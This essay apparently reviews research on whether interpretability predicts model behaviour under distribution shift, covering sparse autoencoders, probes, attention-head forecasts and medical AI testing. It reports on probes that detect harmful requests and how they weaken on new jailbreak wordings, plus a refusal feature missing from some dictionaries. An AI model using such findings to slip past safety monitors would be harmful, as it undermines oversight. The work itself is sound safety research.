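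| Training reviews | Test reviews | F1 with full text | F1 with HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Groceries | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| Groceries | Digital music | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Groceries | Musical instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| Yelp | Film reviews, IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 |

The grocery models show that a model with this kind of transparency can be almost as accurate in a new setting as one without it. But transparency did not prevent a drop in accuracy, since both models lost about 16 points on digital music. The Yelp models show that the transparent model can also be much less accurate. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that HardKuma learned more domain-specific cues from Yelp because that training set was so large. The count of nine out of 12 is also somewhat uncertain, because each comparison rests on five training runs and a test that small can miss a real difference.

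Faithfulness scores did not reliably predict which version of FRESH would perform well. For each of the 18 pairs of training and test reviews, the researchers ranked the attribution methods by the performance of the FRESH model that used them, then compared this ranking with the methods' scores on two measures of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Only four of the 36 correlations were significant, three of them on unfamiliar reviews. With so few methods to rank, only a very strong correlation would have been significant. However, for the model trained on Yelp and tested on SST, the more faithful methods tended to produce worse models.

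### Features that depend on the data

Researchers who study large language models often use sparse autoencoders, which also learn from a particular set of data. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers x, the layer's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that learns to rebuild x from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

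x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ.

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any given word. If every direction has length one, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They call the full set of directions a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average.

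Training minimises the average error over a collection of text, so a dictionary is more likely to include features that are common in that text. Suppose a feature for refusing harmful requests would reduce the error by 5 units whenever it applied, but it applies to only one word in 100,000 on the web. Its average benefit is 0.00005 units per word. A punctuation feature that reduces the error by only 0.1 units, but applies to one word in 100, has an average benefit of 0.001, 20 times as large. In a collection of chats with a language model, refusals might occur once in 500 words, which would raise the refusal feature's average benefit to 0.01.

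Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found this effect in a small chat model. They trained one dictionary on the model's activity for web text and another on its activity for chats, each with 32,768 features. They tried to rebuild the "refusal direction", the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests, from each dictionary. A single feature from the chat dictionary did this better than 32 features from the web dictionary. The main chat feature used was active at the end of harmful requests, while the main web feature was often active at the end of the model's own replies and had no obvious link to refusal.

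The web dictionary lacked a clean feature for refusal, but the usual measure of quality gave little sign of this. On chats, the web dictionary reproduced 75% of the variation in the model's activity, and the chat dictionary reproduced 81%. Kissane and colleagues tested one small model and one dictionary of each kind, and they presented the work as an interim report. They suggest that much larger dictionaries trained on varied data might cover more settings.

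### The living room and the Golden Gate Bridge

A real feature with a sensible label can also stop working when the data change. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. An automatic labelling method described it as responding to "mentions of living rooms". Translating the sentences into French lowered the AUC to 0.64. The feature was more active for the English phrase than for its equivalent in any of 15 other languages, and it was not active for the French phrase at all. The label described the feature well on the English data it was based on, but a reader would naturally have taken it to cover living rooms in any language.

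Templeton and colleagues report a more encouraging case. One feature of Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature was on average the most active one in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary of features only on text. Another feature, which responded to mistakes in Python code, responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

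A dictionary trained on text can work on pictures if the language model represents a picture of the bridge and a description of it in similar ways, so that the same direction fits both. Whether a feature carries over therefore depends on the model as well as the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet may represent ideas more consistently across languages than Gemma 2 9B does, or a famous landmark may be an easier case than a living room. Nobody can tell from these two examples which explanation is right, because the models, dictionaries and concepts all differ.

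The bridge is also a favourable example, because Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward interpretations, which they say are not representative. They measured how reliably the concept was present when a feature was active, but found it harder to measure how reliably a feature was active when the concept was present. The living room feature failed to activate when its concept was present, and a feature that a developer hopes will detect some danger in a new setting could fail in the same way.

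### Detecting harmful requests in new disguises

Two groups tested more systematically whether such features help when the data change. Both trained small classifiers, called probes, on either a model's raw internal activity or features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from it. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn shortcuts.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared feature probes with probes on the raw activity across eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated sentences or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The raw-activity probes generally did better. To test whether the feature probes had relied on shortcuts, the researchers had another language model rank each probe's eight features by relevance on three tasks, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two of these tasks, keeping only the top feature improved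 the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The main problem was that the relevant features themselves, like the one for living rooms, did not generalise.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with something harmful. The shifted test data came from different collections and used new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Some requests were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. A probe on the raw activity reached an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes that used about 20 dictionary features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the shifted data. Training the dictionary further on chats closed about half of the gap.

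The researchers also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, to see whether it had lost anything. The missing information had almost no effect on familiar test data, where these probes performed 0.0018 worse than probes on the original activity. On the shifted data the gap was 0.048, about 27 times as large. Kantamneni and Engels similarly warn in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful it is for other tasks.

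The features were more useful for checking the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so any probe could have used this as a shortcut. They removed this difference before running their experiments. Removing it also helped the probe on raw activity, so some of that probe's success may be due to the autoencoder.

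The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test how well a sparse autoencoder describes a model. Even a perfect description might not produce better probes, because a classifier built from a few clear concepts need not generalise better than one that uses all the available information. He thought the test would be fairer if people chose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

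Marks is right about what the experiments can establish. People defined the category "harmful intent", and the model may have a slightly different one, so a dictionary could describe the model's category accurately and still do badly on the human one. But a developer who wants advance warning about a new setting usually cares about the human category, and the plain probe was better for that purpose.

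*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested plain probes and sparse autoencoders on new combinations of familiar concepts. In its simplest example, the training data contain the first of three concepts with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Both methods can fail on the missing pair when a model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of directions separately for each input, recovered the concepts. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a fixed formula learned from the training data, so the formula may cause the failure even when the data contain every concept.

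### Measuring and correcting the mismatch

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for why dictionaries stop fitting. A model's activity on any collection of text is concentrated in a limited number of directions, which together form its active subspace. A dictionary learns to cover the active subspace for its training data, but that subspace can rotate when the data changes.

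In the simplest case, the familiar activity lies along one line and the new activity along another, at an angle θ to the first. If the dictionary covers only the first line, it misses a share sin²θ of the new activity, measured by squared length. That share is 3% at 10 degrees, 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees.

For many dimensions, Lim and colleagues define a "faithfulness gap":

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖,

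where each Π is the matrix that projects activity onto one of the two subspaces. They prove that the extra activity lost by using the dictionary's subspace instead of the best one of the same size lies between two multiples of Δ². Any gap therefore has some cost, and a small gap can have only a small one.

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer corrects the dictionary in two steps. It first rotates the dictionary's directions into the new subspace, then refits them to reproduce the new activity more accurately, without changing the strength of any feature on any input. In the experiments, this needed only about 2,000 unlabelled samples of the model's activity on new data and took less than three seconds for each of the two smaller models.

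The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on prompts designed to provoke false statements. Comprehensiveness here measures how much the score of the model's answer falls when researchers remove the 32 most important features.

| Dictionary | Gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

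The full correction worked best, but the gap is a poor measure of faithfulness by itself. Rotation alone (second row) removed the gap completely and made the explanation much worse, so a developer who measured only the gap would have chosen the worst of the four dictionaries. The rotated dictionary covered the right subspace, but its individual directions no longer suited the strengths of the features.

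For example, Lim and colleagues looked at the three most important features on a prompt where GPT-2 predicted the word "American". According to the original dictionary, these features together favoured other words over nationalities, with a score of −0.55, but according to the corrected one they favoured nationalities, with a score of +1.39. Someone who relied on the original dictionary would have misread what the features were doing.

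The benefit was much smaller in the largest model Lim and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B, where comprehensiveness rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The correction also changes the features' directions but not their labels, and they note that a feature's meaning and effects depend on its direction. A researcher would therefore have to check that a label such as "living rooms" or "refusal" still describes what the feature does in the new setting.

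A poor fit could at least serve as a warning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can detect small shifts in prompts that worsen language models' performance. A hospital could use such a signal before it had any confirmed diagnoses, if it had records from the new patients to run through the model.

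## Can a neural network's internals predict its behaviour on unseen data?

Mechanistic interpretability has features of both transparency and post hoc explanation, the two categories Lipton distinguishes. Researchers study the structure that produces the network's answers, as they would with a transparent model. But they study it after training, in a network that nobody designed for people to read, and their account of how it works may be wrong.

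*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) contrasts mechanistic methods with older ones, such as heat maps, that relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Mechanistic methods look for circuits, which are groups of connected internal components that together produce a behaviour. According to the review, the limitation of these methods is that they perform poorly under distribution shift.

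Even an imperfect account of how a network works might help predict its behaviour. Two studies from 2025 tested this directly, and both found that internal measurements helped. They differ on whether the measurements must capture something that causes the behaviour.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Two different rules fitted the training strings perfectly. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and the string has n symbols, the rules are:

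- Counting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

Every true string in the training data satisfied both rules, and every false string broke both. A string with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order separates them. One example is)(():

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
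|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened so far, o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far, c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so it is true under the counting rule. It is false under the nesting rule because two brackets have closed by position 3 and only one has opened. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation.

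They tested every network on 1,000 strings of this sort, all out-of-distribution because the training data contained none. A network that follows the nesting rule answers "false" every time and scores 100%, while one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random seeds and strength of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. No single-layer network learned the nesting rule.

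Another 18 networks labelled the new strings by their first symbol alone, answering "true" if it was an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled about half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule remains from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, studying only what these networks rely on in familiar data could miss the part that determines their answers in a new setting.

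### Reading the rule from attention

The researchers then tried to predict each network's rule from its attention heads, using only familiar strings. At the end of the string, where the network produces its answer, they measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to every violation from its attention to every other position. For `)(()`, a head that gave 0.40 of its attention to position 3 and 0.12 to each other position would qualify.

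Familiar strings can reveal this pattern because many false ones also contain violations. In "()))", for example, positions 3 and 4 are violations. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. A network can count brackets without tracking where the violations are, so a hierarchical head suggests that the network has learned something about nesting.

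The researchers predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on those strings. However, 32% of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention, which may explain how some of them scored that well without one.

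The researchers also compared this forecast with two others. One used general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight, that have nothing to do with violations. The other used only the network's depth, number of heads and weight decay, without looking inside it. The table gives the AUC for picking out networks that follow the nesting rule:

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, new combination of depth and weight decay |
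|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already tested other networks trained in the same way, the training settings alone gave the best forecast. Inspection was more useful when the combination of settings was new, and its forecasts were then much better than chance. In both cases, the general statistics did as well as the hierarchical heads. The experiment is good evidence that a network's internals contain information about its future behaviour, but weaker evidence that a person has to understand the internals to use that information. However, someone who relies on the general statistics needs many tested networks to learn how those statistics relate to behaviour.

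### Predictors that work against their own rule

Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether the hierarchical heads help a network apply the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string, which removes any tracking of violations. If the tracking supports the rule, the network should then score lower on the new strings.

The result depended on the type of attention head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend more to positions that are not violations. The new strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so sign-matching heads always attend more to the positions that are not violations.

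Networks with violation-detecting heads did worse after the ablation, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads did better. The sign-matching heads were therefore suppressing the nesting rule, even though both types of head were about equally good predictors that a network followed it. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

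This contrast appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablation tended to lower the score for both types of head. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. Someone with only familiar data could therefore have predicted a network's rule quite well but been wrong about what its heads would do.

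Ablation on familiar strings would not have helped much either. It reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar strings had a correlation of just 0.24 with its effects on new ones. A network may have several ways to get a familiar string right, so losing one makes little difference, but on an unusual string the others may fail. A component that seems unimportant at the first hospital could therefore be essential at the second.

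### Forming questions in English

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger networks, with about 19 million parameters each, that turned English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right answer. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

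The researchers looked for heads that gave more than a fifth of their attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences, just before the network wrote the question. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 networks. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply roughly these numbers:

| | Mostly moved the main auxiliary | Mostly moved the first auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
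| Has such a head | 45 | 14 |
| No such head | 8 | 12 |

The head helps predict which rule a network follows, since 76% of the networks that had one followed the main-clause rule, compared with 40% of the others. But always predicting the main-clause rule would be right for 67% of the networks, and using the head raises this only to about 72%.

The clue may be weaker here because the main auxiliary was also the first auxiliary in every training sentence, so a head that found it could have been following either rule. A network that only counts brackets, by contrast, does not need the positions of violations. Ablating the heads changed the networks' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so these heads predicted the rule but did not noticeably support or suppress it.

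### Copying a value from one question to another

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which individual answers from a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were correct.

In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies in a range, as in "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." Earlier research found that a related language model solves this task by checking whether the price is above the lower limit (check P) and whether it is below the upper limit (check Q). The answer is "yes" only if both are true.

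An interchange intervention tests whether some part of the model's internal activity holds the result of a check. For Q, it might go like this:

1. The model answers a base question about a $12 item and a range of $5 to $10. P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "no".
2. It answers a source question about a $6 item and a range of $2 to $8. P and Q are both true, so the answer is "yes".
3. The researchers run the base question again, but replace the activity that is supposed to hold Q with the activity from the source question.
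4. If that activity does hold Q, the model now has two true checks and should answer "yes", even though $12 is still outside the range.

The replacement usually affects only a few directions in the model's activity. If r_base and r_source are the lists of internal numbers for the two questions, and Π projects onto the directions that hold the check, the new list is

r_new = (I − Π)·r_base + Π·r_source.

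Huang and colleagues found these directions by training on 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly. They adjusted Π until the replacements changed the answers as the two-check account predicted. They found both checks in the middle layers, at the point where the model processes the whole-number part of the item's price.

### Checking an unfamiliar answer

Counterfactual simulation uses the same replacement to judge a new answer. Suppose the question is now in lira, the range is 5 to 10, the item costs 7, and the model answers "yes". If it used its normal method, both checks must have come out true. The researchers copy its value for Q into a dollar question whose P is true and whose Q is false. That answer should change from "no" to "yes". They repeat this with k familiar questions, do the same for P, and calculate

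score = (number of answers that change as expected) / (number of replacements).

A high score suggests that the model solved the lira question in its normal way and is probably right, while a low score suggests that it reached "yes" some other way. The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. However, if the model wrongly took 12 lira to be less than 10 and stored "true" for Q in the usual place, the replacements would work perfectly and the wrong answer would get a high score.

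Huang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. A confidence score is based on the probability the model gives to its own words. The ordinary probe learned to separate right answers from wrong ones by the activity at the end of the question. They tried two shifts on each of five tasks, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy without changing how the task should be solved. The drop ranged from 1 to 27 percentage points. The table shows the AUC for one shift in each task, with the best of several confidence scores:

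| Task | Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | Lira for dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name is not repeated? | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is the city in? | Both worked examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
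| Keep quiet about Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten shifts, and it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its main advantage was stability. On the price task, the ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on familiar questions, by 0.955 to 0.907, but fell to 0.627 when the dollar sign was replaced. Confidence was also erratic. In the Harry Potter task, one confidence measure scored 0.931 when the passages were longer but 0.491, no better than guessing, when the request was reworded.

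The researchers also varied the size of one shift. In the city task, the model was 89% accurate when both worked examples were from Vietnam and 72% when both were from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

The method did less well on the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law. On familiar questions, it scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. The only mechanism these questions share is the one for picking an option, so the researchers could check whether the model had connected its choice to the right letter, but not whether it knew the subject. Adding a misleading fifth option interferes with this mechanism, and on those questions the method again did slightly better than confidence.

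A hospital also can't use a high AUC to work out how often the model will be wrong. Huang and colleagues' test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but a method could rank answers just as well whether 5% or 40% of them are wrong. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to decide which scores count as low, and a cut-off that works on familiar questions may not work on new ones.

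### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict how it will behave. In their experiment, many features predicted correct answers on familiar questions. Few still did after the data shifted, and most of those affected the model's answers. The researchers reason, plausibly, that a feature the model doesn't use may correlate with correct answers by coincidence, and that the correlation can disappear when the data change.

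Li and colleagues argue that something can predict an outcome without causing it. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a weaker response to a painkiller. A dentist could use hair colour as a warning even though dyeing the hair wouldn't change the patient's response. They also doubt that interventions always give cleaner evidence. Editing a single gene can trigger a cell's defences against tumours and distort the experiment, and disabling part of a neural network may also have side effects.

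Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the two forecasts are separated:

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they predict | The rule a whole network follows | Whether a single answer is correct |
| What they compare | Hundreds of networks | Many answers from one model |
| What they need from the new setting | Results for other networks, if they use general attention statistics | The new questions and the model's activity on them |
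| What could break the forecast | A network trained in a different way | A question the model solves by a different method |

A non-causal sign can predict behaviour across networks because the same training process produces both the sign and the rule. It would not help sort one network's answers, since the network either has the head or doesn't. Sorting them requires something that varies from question to question, and the results of the model's own checks are an obvious candidate.

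The two papers conflict on the general principle that only features a model uses in producing its answers can be reliable. The sign-matching heads are a counterexample, at least if "uses" means that the features help produce the answers they predict. Li and colleagues describe the result as a proof that such cases exist, and it did not recur in their English experiment, so it does not settle whether causal features are usually the better choice.

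Huang and colleagues' own results show that a feature's causal role is not enough to make it a good predictor either. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answers but poorly predicted which were correct, probably because the model computes these features properly even when it later makes a mistake. For example, a model could read a price correctly and then compare it with the wrong limit.

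The weak correlation of 0.24 shows that the effect of an intervention on familiar data is a poor guide to its effect on new data. This is much less of a problem for counterfactual simulation than for causal methods that rely on earlier results, because counterfactual simulation takes activity from each new question and tests its effect again. The method therefore can't be used until the new questions are available.

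### A failure predicted from attention

In the bracket forecasts, researchers choose between rules they already knew, and in counterfactual simulation they judge answers the model has already given. By contrast, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism to come up with a failure nobody had been looking for.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, calculate how much space is left and compare this with the length of the next word. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line, and it gives this a probability of 0.79.

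Some of the attention heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. The researchers examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that they sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This string appears in records of changes to code, where it may make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. The researchers therefore reasoned that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose.

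When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break. As expected, the heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@". To test whether any nonsense characters would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that strongly disrupted the prediction came mostly from code. The more a pair drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction.

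This result is closer to Darwin's prediction of the moth than the others are, because it rests on a reason why the model should fail and could easily have turned out wrong. It also draws on both sides of the causal dispute. The researchers had used interventions to confirm that the model relies on its character count, but got the idea for the failure by observing attention patterns.

However, the idea came from looking at code as well as prose. Someone who had studied the heads only on ordinary wrapped text would have had no reason to suspect "@@". The result also shows that one input causes trouble, but not how often the model would fail on, say, a collection of legal documents.

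### Recent tests

Several papers from 2026 try to make such forecasts more general. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) needs the least information about the new setting, since it uses only the models' weights to rank them by their expected accuracy there. It extracts a circuit for each class of image and predicts worse generalisation if the circuit for one class changes between kinds of data, or if the circuits for different classes become alike. When researchers gradually moved an image generator from one kind of picture to another, the method's score changed steadily with the size of the shift. A ranking could help a hospital choose between models, but it would not show whether the best one was good enough.

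A circuit can only support a forecast if it stays much the same when the data change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests this by finding the circuit for a class of photographs, finding it again in a shifted set of photographs of the same class, and measuring the overlap:

overlap = (components in both circuits) / (components in either circuit).

Two circuits of 80 components that share 60 have an overlap of 0.6, because they contain 100 distinct components between them. The paper's method leaves out components that depend on the particular sample of images, and the resulting circuits generally overlapped more across datasets than circuits found in the usual way. On one set of unusual images, though, the overlap varied widely between classes for both methods.

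*Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains a model so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, then uses that circuit to predict the original model's errors. The circuit's preference between the possible answers gave a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of the same size from the original model. The paper defines errors by the original model's own preference between those answers, so that preference would have an AUC of 1, which makes the circuit less useful as a warning than its score suggests. The experiment shows that a small circuit can approximate the whole model rather well, but it isn't mainly a test on shifted data.

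*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test on strong models, a competition based on olympiad mathematics. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. It must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The organisers planned to use at least eight of the best models from an earlier contest and 30 unpublished test problems, which gives about 240 cases. They exclude cases where the model's behaviour is not clear-cut, so the scores may overstate how well a method would do on all problems.

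The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on its internal activity was right in up to 58% of cases, give or take about 7.5 points, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%, give or take about 10 points. In Huang and colleagues' study, by contrast, features tied to a known mechanism beat confidence under most of the shifts. The probe had no known mechanism to draw on, because nobody has worked out how these models solve olympiad problems.

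The final leaderboard was due on 1 December 2026, with a workshop on 11 and 12 December. Entries may use any signal, including the probabilities the model assigns to its words, so a high score would not by itself show that understanding a mechanism helped. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare the best interpretability entries with the best entries that don't use the model's internals.

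### What limits the use of these methods

A developer who wanted to copy the bracket experiment would need many networks trained on the same task, and results for some of them in the new setting. That is realistic for networks that take minutes to train, but a hospital that buys one large model has no such collection. Li and colleagues also expect single attention heads and random seeds to matter less in larger models, so even a developer who could train hundreds of them might find no head as informative as the ones in the bracket networks.

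They also knew in advance which two rules the networks might learn, and so which pattern to look for. Lee and colleagues make a related point about predictions based on the geometry of a model's internal activity. Angles between groups of features, the number of dimensions they occupy and the distances between concepts can each lead to a different forecast. A forecast therefore only counts as a prediction if the researcher chose the measure before seeing the results.

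Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, but someone must already know how the model solves the task. Researchers had worked this out for tasks involving price ranges and repeated names, which are much simpler than diagnosis. The method is also slow, because each new answer requires several extra runs of the model.

The most serious gap concerns shortcuts. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that leave the right way of solving the task unchanged, but a shortcut fails because the method the model learned no longer works. Suppose a researcher has located the activity in Model B that represents the scanner tag. At the second hospital, B detects the tag as reliably as before, so every replacement works as expected and every diagnosis gets a high score, although half of the diagnoses are wrong.

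The first stage of the method could still have caught the problem at the first hospital, before any patient from the second had been scanned. A researcher who assumed that Model B used the clinical sign would have tried copying the sign's value from one patient's scan to another, and the diagnoses would not have changed as expected. But to predict B's behaviour at the second hospital, the researcher would also have had to find out what B was using instead and how that hospital assigns its scanners.

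## Is testing in new settings enough without either?

A hospital could avoid many of these difficulties by testing the model on its own patients. If the diagnoses are right often enough, it may not matter that nobody can explain how the model reaches them. Grote calls this strategy reliabilism. Several writers on medicine defend a version of it, arguing that claims about how a model will perform in a new setting should rest on tests.

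### Treatments that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

London argues first that medical knowledge is patchy. Engineers can explain why an arch will hold because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often know only a few of them. The theories that fill the gaps also have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. Finally, London argues that inaccuracy hurts patients through missed diagnoses and needless further tests, and concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice".

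London still wants regulators to limit each model to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would test the model on varied datasets, look for conditions in which it fails, and compare it with ordinary care in a trial.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when a model moves between hospitals. Human bodies respond to aspirin in much the same way everywhere, so a trial in one city is evidence about how it will work in another, even if nobody knows the mechanism. A diagnostic model also depends on scanners, record-keeping and doctors' habits, which can differ even between nearby hospitals. A model therefore probably needs testing at more sites than a drug does.

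Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who study AI in medicine, reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the failings of post hoc explanations. A heat map can show that a network relied on one part of the lung, but not whether it responded to disease or to a texture left by the scanner. A doctor may assume that the network used the same signs she would have. The researchers argued that current explanations can't justify decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough testing inside and outside the original hospital as a more direct route to safe models.

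Other work supports their doubts about explanations. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of systems that advise clinicians, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a study in which heat maps located disease on X-rays less well than radiologists did. That result is ambiguous, because a map that misses the disease may misrepresent how the network made its prediction, or may correctly show that the network relied on other parts of the image.

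*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models against London's charge. It points out that patients benefit from a model only if doctors use its output well, and testing the model alone doesn't measure how well they use it. This is a reason to test doctors and models together, as London's trials would, but it doesn't show that transparency improves predictions of how a model will perform.

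### Trust between scientists

Philosophers of science have had a related dispute about whether a good record is enough. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that it is not. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't fully check. Koskinen holds that this takes trust as well as reliance, and that people can trust only those who can answer for what they do. Someone who crosses a bridge, for example, trusts the engineers rather than the bridge. Nobody knows everything relevant about how a large neural network reaches its outputs, so Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full responsibility for the network and there is nobody to trust.

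Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that people can be responsible for something without fully understanding how it works. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old causes, although they don't understand how the child's brain works. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so Koskinen's condition would make every scientist untrustworthy. Peters argues that scientists earn trust by submitting to outside checks such as reporting rules and replication, and that developers can submit their models to similar checks.

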